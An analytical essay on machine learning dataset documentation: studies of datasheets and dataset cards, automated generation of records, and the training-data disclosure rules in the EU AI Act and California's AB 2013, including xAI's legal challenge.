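In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), Karen Boyd (not danah boyd) studied engineers' *ethical sensitivity*, meaning how readily they notice, analyse and act on the parts of their work that affect society. In a study published in 2021, Karen Boyd gave 23 participants a deliberately troublesome dataset and a machine learning problem to solve with it, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Eleven also got a datasheet that Boyd had written.

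Participants with the datasheet opened it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. But Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that people without documentation often recognised similar problems once the researcher prompted them. Both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a plan.

So a good datasheet can help people notice problems sooner. Few dataset makers know what is wrong with their data and have time to explain it, as Boyd did. The groups were small, and Boyd recorded what people said rather than how well their models worked. Boyd also counted ethical concerns, whereas boyd and Crawford worried mostly about what people conclude from data. To test boyd and Crawford's argument, a researcher would have to check whether people with a datasheet make fewer false claims about a population.

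Rolf and colleagues' skin-lesion program did better without the SONIC images, which is indirect evidence that knowing the provenance of data can help improve a model. But they were looking for such effects, and an engineer with the same record of sources might never run the comparison.

### What happens when practitioners write the record

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues studied the people who would have to write datasheets. In the summer of 2020 they interviewed 14 practitioners on four teams at one large technology company, twice each. Between the interviews, participants answered the datasheet's questions on a 15-page form for a dataset they had recently worked with. The researchers analysed 11 completed forms.

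Participants gave the least detail on the points that matter most to boyd and Crawford's argument. When asked whether there were tasks for which nobody should use the dataset, five answered with some version of "no", and others mentioned only restrictions from company policy or regulation. When asked whether anything about the data's composition or collection might affect later uses, one participant called the question too broad and another said they "cannot predict the future". Many answered only the first part of a question and skipped the request for details.

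Participants mostly wanted to know whether they had permission to use a dataset, and gave little thought to whether it suited the purpose. They also wrote documentation for themselves, without explaining terms an outsider would not know. One explained doing the minimum by saying, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

Several thought that the code that produces a dataset documents it better than prose does, because prose goes out of date. This is partly right, since code shows exactly which records a program kept. But code that collected tweets from Twitter's 1 per cent feed would not show how Twitter had chosen them.

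One team started keeping a short record of where each dataset came from after someone built a model on data with no such record. A member called that data "useless just because there was no documentation on it". Others said the exercise had made them think about their data, and that records would help new colleagues and preserve the knowledge of people who leave. However, one participant said most colleagues only glanced at the team's wiki page before asking for a meeting.

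Heger and colleagues say their study should not be read as an evaluation of datasheets. They gave participants all the questions at once, after the data existed, and without the guidance on when to answer each one. Gebru and colleagues had intended dataset creators to adapt the questions to their own work. Ten of the 14 participants also chose a dataset that keeps growing, although datasheets were designed for fixed ones. Interviews at one company can reveal ways that documentation goes wrong, but not how often.

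Only two of the participants were preparing data for people outside the company, so the public records that researchers can count are a selected sample of all records. Internal records may be better or worse than the public ones.

### How many datasets have a record

The largest count is of datasets on Hugging Face, where a dataset's documentation is a file called a dataset card. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined the 24,065 datasets on the site on 16 March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty. That left 7,433 datasets, or 30.9 per cent of the total, with any documentation in the card.

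Most datasets had no documentation, but the 7,433 that did accounted for 95.0 per cent of all downloads. The share of downloads better reflects what users encounter. It does not show that documentation attracts users, because well-funded makers may both document their data better and produce more popular data.

Hugging Face's community recommends five sections for a dataset card, covering the dataset's description, structure and creation, considerations for using it, and additional information such as the licence. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with a card, 86.0 per cent had all five sections filled in, compared with 7.9 per cent of datasets with a card but no downloads. Yang and colleagues counted a section as filled in if they found a matching title with text underneath, so a single vague sentence was enough.

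The considerations section should cover social impact, biases and other known limitations. It was the most neglected section, making up only 2.1 per cent of the text in the 100 most downloaded cards, against 36.2 per cent for the description and 33.6 per cent for the structure. When makers did write it, it averaged about 98 words. Some of these passages are specific enough to help, such as a warning that women were underrepresented among the speakers in a set of recordings.

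Dataset makers who submit to NeurIPS face more pressure to document their data. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports that the conference opened a datasets track in 2021, encouraged authors to use formats such as datasheets and data statements, and later tightened its licensing rules. It argues that the rules still mainly call for descriptive facts.

Even there, *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) found that 6 of 25 randomly chosen datasets published in the track between 2021 and 2023 had no datasheet or similar document. Because the sample was small, the share across the track could be anywhere from about 11 to 43 per cent. Some authors had altered a standard form and left out essential details, and some answers were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

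Bhardwaj and colleagues also found records hard to grade. Their rubric had 19 dimensions drawn from the work of archivists and data curators. On one dataset's treatment of ethics, one rater gave full marks, another partial marks and a third none. Raters disagreed on 32 per cent of ratings in training and 7 per cent in the last round, after they had revised the rubric and its instructions. Any figure for the share of "good" records therefore depends heavily on who graded them and how long they practised.

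By 2025 NeurIPS required a Croissant record. In *Croissant Baker*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) could retrieve one for 426 of the 497 papers in that year's dataset track (85.7 per cent). This is much higher than the share of Hugging Face datasets that had a card in 2023, though researchers submitting to a leading conference would probably have documented more even without the requirement. Outside the conference, more than 700,000 datasets now have Croissant records, largely because hosting sites generate them from the files.

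### How often records cover sampling and known weaknesses

A few researchers have looked for particular kinds of information in documentation records, because counting them does not show how often the documentation covers the data's origins and weaknesses, which concerned boyd and Crawford.

*On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares the 232 papers that described datasets in the NeurIPS track from 2021 to 2023 with papers in data journals, which publish descriptions of scientific datasets. About 65 per cent of the NeurIPS papers stated limits on how far the data generalise, against 8 per cent of the journal papers. Differences in subject may explain part of the gap, because a paper about ocean temperatures has less reason to discuss which people its data represent. But the gap was similar for language datasets, where 72 per cent of the NeurIPS papers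 and 17 per cent of the journal papers described the setting in which people spoke or wrote.

The dataset papers that Arda and colleagues collected for their Croissant study allow a finer comparison. They tested their software on 88 papers, for which at least three people had checked each entry against the paper.

| Information | Papers examined | Share that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations of any kind | 88 dataset papers | 97% |
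| Possible biases | 88 dataset papers | 77% |
| Limits on generalising | 232 NeurIPS papers | 65% |
| Limits on generalising | Data-journal papers | 8% |
| Who labelled the data | 88 dataset papers | 43% |
| When the makers collected the data | 88 dataset papers | 27% |
| What data is missing | 88 dataset papers | 13% |

Almost every paper mentions some limitation, but far fewer give the facts a reader would need to work out the consequences. An author can write that a dataset "may contain biases" without investigating anything, but has to know how the data were collected to give the dates of collection or the number and kind of missing records.

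These counts don't show how often makers describe their sampling. There is no entry for it among the 17 subsections that Hugging Face's community recommends or the 30 fields in Arda and colleagues' Croissant list. The information may appear under "source data" or "data collection", and all 88 papers said something about collection, but a maker can fill in that entry by naming a website without saying how its pages were chosen. The datasheet has a question on sampling strategy, and Bhardwaj and colleagues' rubric requires makers to define the population and comment on whether the sample represents it. Sampling is the item closest to boyd and Crawford's concern, but it is one of the hardest to count because widely used formats that software can read have no separate field for it.

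### What the large AI companies disclose

Most of the largest training datasets are never posted on a public site, so counts of cards leave them out. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of large models out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, their models and how the models are used. The average score fell from 58 to about 40 in the 2025 edition. Some of the drop may come from new indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The researchers listed training data among the subjects companies were most opaque about.

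Scores ranged from 14, for xAI and Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal, although disclosure may harm its business less than it would harm a company competing to have the strongest model.

A long report can still contain little information about training data. Winecoff and Bogen mention OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as an example of reports that can run to more than 50 pages. It gives the model's scores on many examinations but does not identify the sources of its training data. OpenAI declined to describe how it had constructed the dataset, citing competition and safety.

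### Whether the records are right

In an audit published in 2024, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning researchers and lawyers led by Shayne Longpre, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins and compared the licences they found with those on popular hosting sites. The sites left out the licence more than 70 per cent of the time, and the audit reported error rates above 50 per cent. Winecoff and Bogen also cite research that found wrong licences in published documentation. A developer who relies on such documentation may break the terms of a licence without knowing it.

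A later audit by the Initiative covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80 per cent of the content in widely used ones came from sources that restricted commercial use, so terms were often lost when somebody repackaged the material. Descriptions of sampling can be lost in the same way, since the maker of a combined dataset may copy the files without the documentation. The audit also found that the balance of countries and languages across these datasets had not improved much since 2013, although the number of languages had grown.

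Records that software generates from a dataset's files also contain errors. Al Attrach and colleagues uploaded seven datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle and examined the Croissant records that the sites produced. The records listed some date-and-time columns as dates only and some identification numbers as text, and they omitted the structure of some scientific recordings. These mistakes are easy to find by opening the files.

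An auditor can usually check a licence because the original terms are still online, but may have nothing to compare with a statement that a sample is random or that nobody removed any records. The Initiative's error rates for licences therefore do not show how accurately documentation describes sampling, which dataset makers may report more or less carefully than licences.

### What the reviews found

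Winecoff and Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy organisation, reviewed 37 proposed ways to document AI data, models and systems, and 22 papers with evidence about their use. They wrote that documentation might help by warning later users, giving teams something to discuss, prompting people to consider ethics, and making development more careful. They found little evidence directly linking documentation to better outcomes.

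Most of the proposals Winecoff and Bogen reviewed had been tested only for feasibility, meaning that somebody had filled in the form for a real or imagined system. Of the papers with evidence, eleven studied practitioners in a controlled setting, as Karen Boyd's did, and seven studied people in their own workplaces. Winecoff and Bogen chose the papers for their relevance, partly on experts' advice, so another reviewer might have picked different ones.

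The workplace studies mostly agree about why people skip documentation or do it badly. The person who writes a record gets little from it, because its main readers are on other teams. Companies rarely consider documentation in promotions, and tend to insist on it only when a regulator or a client does. People in a hurry copy text from the record of an earlier system, even where it doesn't apply. People who wait until the end of a project have forgotten details and have to reconstruct them.

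Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Repair*, reviewed 59 publications on dataset documentation, selected from 1,582 search results. Fifty-one proposed a tool and eight studied tools in use. For 30 of the 51 tools, the designers did not mention involving the people who would use them or be affected by them. The designers of only two tools reported both asking for such people's views and incorporating those views into the tool.

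They also found that designers mostly put off working out how a tool would fit into a company's systems, a conference's procedures or the law, and they call the plans for this "mostly aspirational". In their view the designers put the burden on individual workers, who may lack the authority or the records to answer the questions. For example, the datasheet includes a question about how much the people who collected the data were paid, and an engineer may have no access to that information. The team recommends that researchers pause designing new tools and study what prevents organisations from adopting the existing ones.

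This review shows what designers wrote about their tools, which is weaker evidence of what organisations later did with them. Croissant began as another proposal, and hosting sites and NeurIPS then built it into their procedures. Its adoption rose when institutions took on part of the work and required the rest, which supports the team's main point.

### Whether software should write the records

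Of the 51 tools in the review, 25 rely on people to write the documentation, 17 combine human text with software, and 9 generate it almost entirely from machine-readable information. The last two groups have grown in recent years as language models have improved, and their growth has revived a disagreement about what documentation is for.

Gebru and colleagues advised against automating the datasheet because automation would "run counter to our objective of encouraging dataset creators to carefully reflect". On this view, much of the benefit comes from answering the questions. A creator who has to state whom the data leave out may realise that nobody has checked, and may still be able to collect more. A program that fills in the answer from existing documents removes that chance to notice the gap. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues add that shorter and more automatic versions tend to drop the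 questions meant to provoke thought.

The practical argument for automating documentation is the amount of work. People created more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face in 2025. Writing a Croissant record by hand takes an estimated 15 to 30 minutes, so documenting all of them would take 8,000 to 16,000 hours a month. Longer forms take more time, and one company's template for describing an AI system took between 6 and 24 hours to complete. Without automation, most datasets will probably have no documentation, in which case their makers will not have reflected on them either.

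The evidence from Heger and colleagues is mixed on whether documenting data by hand prompts reflection. Some participants said that it made them think, but five still answered that there was nothing the data should not be used for. Participants wanted as much automation as possible, which Heger and colleagues concluded would conflict with the aim of prompting reflection.

Al Attrach and colleagues' program describes a dataset by reading its files on the user's own computer, which matters for hospital records that users aren't allowed to upload. It described one 3.7-gigabyte medical database in about 32 seconds. It produced valid records for 24 of 25 datasets from the NeurIPS track, and the data types it gave for fields matched those in the submitted records 97.9 per cent of the time. It does not infer intended uses, collection methods or limitations, which have to come from a person or from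 an AI system whose output a person reviews.

Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems on automatically extracting all 30 Croissant fields from dataset papers. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper in one pass, scored 0.71 out of 1. It scored 0.98 on intended uses, 0.87 on limitations and 0.25 on missing data, though the last score is based on just the 11 papers that discussed missing data. Splitting the job among several AI agents made the results worse. For the systems billed by use, a pass over one paper cost about 20 US cents on average.

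Arda and colleagues had people check drafts, and the reviewers rated answers as partly or wholly wrong 17 per cent of the time. Of those errors, 43 per cent were incomplete answers, about 20 per cent were correct information in the wrong field, and only about 10 per cent were fabrications.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, had ten smaller or cheaper AI models write cards for models and datasets, based on research papers, in 2,541 test cases. The AI models filled in more than 70 per cent of the expected entries on explicit information, such as a model's design, but fewer than half on ethics and maintenance. Dataset cards were consistently worse than model cards, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the lack of detail about data in the papers. AI models also wrote the reference cards and graded most of the results, which makes these scores less reliable.

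Better models will probably extract more, but they cannot extract information that nobody wrote down. Only 24 of the 88 papers that Arda and colleagues examined gave the dates of collection, so the correct output for the other 64 was a blank. A blank can prompt the dataset's maker to check the collection logs. If a program fills it with a plausible sentence, readers can no longer tell that the information is missing.

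Zhang and colleagues therefore want people to treat generated cards as drafts and check them. How well that works depends on how critically people read the drafts, and Arda and colleagues have a little evidence on this. Their human reviewers started from answers that one model had written. When the team repeated the exercise for 10 papers with drafts from a different model, the ranking of the systems stayed the same, but each model scored better against answers based on its own drafts. The reviewers may have tended to accept what the drafts said, even though they were volunteers with experience in evaluating machine learning and worked through a structured set of checks. A dataset's maker checking a draft before a deadline would probably accept more of it.

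## What the law requires of training data records

Governments can bind every company that sells in their territory, while conferences and hosting sites can set conditions only for their users. In 2024 the European Union and California each adopted a law that requires companies to document the data behind their AI systems. The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for *high-risk systems* and another for *general-purpose models*, such as the language models behind chatbots. High-risk systems include those for hiring, education, biometrics and access to essential services, and some that manufacturers build into regulated products. California's law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), covers generative AI, which produces text, pictures and similar material.

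Only the EU's rules for high-risk systems require representative data. The other two sets of rules require a public description of the data, whether or not the data are representative.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California, generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record | The system's provider | The model's provider | The developer, or anyone who substantially modifies the system |
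| What it contains | Technical documentation, including datasheets | A summary that follows an official template | Documentation on 12 topics |
| Who reads it | Regulators and certifying bodies | The public | The public |
| When the duty starts | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into products | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models | 1 January 2026 |
| Penalty | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | The same, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | None in the law itself, but the state can sue under its Unfair Competition Law |

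### Representative data for high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out the main duty, as amended in July 2026. The data a provider uses to train, validate and test a high-risk system must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also suit the place and setting where customers will use the system, and have appropriate statistical properties for the people the system will affect.

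Providers' data management must also cover where the data came from, how they collected it and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. They must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent" and identify gaps that would stop them complying. A company that treated phone calls as a measure of closeness would therefore have to say so, as boyd and Crawford wanted, but this does not show that the law's drafters had read their article.

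The provider must prepare technical documentation before selling the system. Annex IV of the Act requires this to include, where relevant, "datasheets" that describe the training data, their provenance and main characteristics, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them. Gebru and colleagues used the same word, but the Act's drafters credited no source for it. A complete account of how the provider selected the data would largely answer the question on sampling strategy in Gebru and colleagues' datasheet.

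The documentation is for regulators and certifying bodies, not the public. An employer or hospital that buys the system receives instructions for use, which must include information about the training data only where appropriate.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a summary by the law firm Garrigues, the package took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the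 requirements begin.

To check whether a dataset covers an ethnic group, a company has to know people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts it from recording. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also extend the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias.

### The meaning of "sufficiently representative"

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", a standard that hardly any real dataset could meet. Baker Botts' *Preparing for the EU AI Act Data Governance* shows that the text, as amended by the European Parliament in June 2023, already used "sufficiently representative". The Commission's short summary at the top of its Article 10 page still omits "sufficiently" and describes the data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors". That summary has no legal force,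 and a company that followed it literally would be aiming for a standard that lawmakers had abandoned.

Article 10 sets no threshold for "sufficiently representative". Suppose a company sells a program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs in Portugal, and trains it on the performance records of 200,000 warehouse workers across Europe. The relevant population is the people who will apply for the Portuguese jobs. Even a complete set of worker records would be a selected sample of applicants, because it would omit everyone employers turned down. The company may combine datasets to meet the standard, and could add records from a trial in which employers hired some applicants at random. Article 10 does not settle whether the company must add such records, or how large an error would be acceptable without them.

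The phrase also covers both training and test data, which have different requirements. Rolf and colleagues' formula implies that a program trained on data matching the Portuguese applicants exactly might work badly for small groups among them. A test set for estimating the program's overall error rate has to match the applicants' proportions, or let the company weight the results to match. A technical standard could usefully treat the two separately.

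Requiring data to be representative for a particular purpose is still better than requiring representativeness in general, because the provider must specify which people the data should represent and for what use, as Chasalow and Levy recommended.

### Models without an intended purpose

The Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform, so such a model has no single intended purpose. Nobody can judge whether its training data are sufficiently representative under Article 10, because there is no particular group of users or place to compare them with. The Act therefore does not apply that test to the model itself.

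The difficulty returns when someone builds a high-risk system on the model. If the Portuguese recruitment company adapts a language model using 5,000 job applications, it can document those applications but not the trillions of words that the model's maker used earlier. Article 10 does not specify whether the duty extends to those words. But the company can test the finished program on data that represent Portuguese applicants, because Article 10 also covers testing data. The test would show whether the program works for them, though not why it might fail.

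Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, a model's provider must give companies that build on the model some information about the type and provenance of its training data. It must give regulators more on request, including how it obtained and selected the data. Open-source models are mostly exempt from these private disclosures, but every provider must publish a summary of the training content.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form of this summary. A provider must publish the summary on its website by the time it releases the model in the EU. If the provider later trains the model on new data that change the summary's content, it must update the summary at least every six months.

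- **Size.** The provider ticks one of three ranges for each kind of data. For text they are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Two models could tick the middle box although one had learned from thousands of times as much text as the other.
- **People and places.** The provider describes the languages in the data. It has to mention regional or demographic characteristics of the data as a whole only where the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to give.
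- **Sources.** The provider names the large public datasets it used. If it ran its own web crawler, it describes the kinds of sites, including their geographical and demographic characteristics, and lists the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 names, whichever is lower.

The list of domain names is the most useful part of the summary for working out who is missing, because an outsider can sort the sites by country or type. But a provider that takes its pages from Common Crawl does not have to give one. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset under the template, so the provider only has to name it, link to it and describe in general terms how it chose its part of the archive. If the provider's filter had removed one group's text far more often than another's, as C4's word list did, the summary would not have to mention it.

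The Commission's stated aims partly conflict with what its template requires. In its notice, the Commission says that the summary may help companies that build on a model to assess the diversity of its data, but also that the template does not require "the exact mix and composition of data sources". If a summary lists English web pages, Polish legislation and users' chats, a company cannot tell whether the Polish text is a hundredth of the total or a third. To protect trade secrets, the Commission did not require providers to disclose the mix or exactly how they curate their data. Its first aim was to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and someone checking whether a company copied a website needs the site's name more than its share of the data.

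### The first summaries

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found four. They also assessed a fifth document, from Microsoft, that resembled the template but did not carry its title. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The duty to publish had applied to new models for five months, but the EU's AI Office could not yet fine anyone. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements.

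Blankvoort and colleagues scored each document on up to 242 points, leaving out points that did not apply. One of them scored the documents and another checked the scores. The scores measure how fully and clearly a company completed the template and how usable the result was, not whether a reader could judge what the data represent.

Apertus, a family of language models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend its summary as an example to other providers. Bria, a company that makes image models, scored 87 and 95 per cent while disclosing far less information. Bria trains only on licensed material, for which the template requires providers to do little more than confirm that licences exist and tick the type of data. A reader of Bria's summary could learn that the company paid for its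 images, but not which countries or people they show.

The summary for Bielik, a Polish language model, comes closer to describing what its data can represent, although it scored lower. SpeakLeash, the project behind it, used an optional field to explain that the data focus on Polish and EU law and administration and include Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two languages spoken by minorities in Poland. A developer could reasonably infer that the model learned more about Polish officialdom than about everyday Polish speech. But Bielik is adapted from a Mistral model, and a provider that adapts a model has to describe only the data it added. Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary for any of Mistral's models, so most of Bielik's training data remained undescribed.

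Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33 and 25 per cent. It omitted some sections and answered one question about data sources with a statement that Microsoft "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

The four summaries and one similar document come mostly from small or open projects, so they are weak evidence of what large companies will publish now that the AI Office can fine them. They do show that a provider can complete the template well without giving the proportions needed to judge representativeness.

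### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 applies to any generative AI system released to Californians since 1 January 2022, whether or not people pay for it. Section 3111 of the state's Civil Code lists 12 topics that a developer must cover on its website. The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serve the system's purpose, the approximate number of data points, any cleaning and the reason for it, and the period of collection. No topic covers sampling, the people in the data or the people missing from it.

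The stated aim of California's AB 2013 is closer to boyd and Crawford's concern than the aim of the EU summary is. Perkins Coie's *AB 2013 New California AI Law Mandates Disclosure GenAI Training Data* quotes a hope that users will "compare competing systems and services" and make up for the shortcomings of the one they choose.

The published disclosures allow little comparison. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes OpenAI's as a single account of data across its systems. It lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. Readers cannot tell how the data differ between OpenAI's models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material. Sokhansanj (2026),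 in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures high-level and general, especially OpenAI's.

These disclosures list kinds of sources. Someone asking whether a chatbot's answers reflect public opinion in Kenya would learn only that some of the data came from the web. The disclosures may still satisfy the law, which requires only a "high-level summary" and does not define the term. As of January 2026, California's attorney general had not issued guidance or started any enforcement.

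### The dispute over trade secrets

xAI sued California in December 2025, days before the duty began. The company argues that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets without compensation, in breach of the Fifth. It says its datasets are, in words reported by Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), "valuable precisely because they are not public". In its appeal, it added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

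California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, much like other disclosures companies must make, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The state also argues that the summaries help people judge where a system's biases or limitations come from. Sokhansanj points out that the law requires no reporting on bias.

A federal judge refused in early March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge criticised xAI in the order for resorting to "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand such information would end. The court had not ruled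 by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law, so it will not settle the constitutional questions.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' worry that a broad ruling in the case could undo other AI disclosure laws across the United States. A group of AI researchers told the court that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They warned that secrecy can hide personal information, illegal material and test questions that a model has already seen.

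Sokhansanj's main argument against xAI's trade-secret claim is that OpenAI and Anthropic complied without apparent difficulty. This is a persuasive legal argument, but it depends on the summaries being vague. If California required companies to disclose the share of data from each source, readers would learn much more about whom the data represent, but xAI's claim would also become stronger.

A company could publish useful facts without naming its suppliers, such as the rough share of its training text in each language or its model's error rates for users in different countries. Neither law requires this for general-purpose models. For details that really are secret, the EU's AI Office can already demand the fuller private record. Officials can then use it to check how a company selected its data, but analysts outside government who rely on the model cannot.
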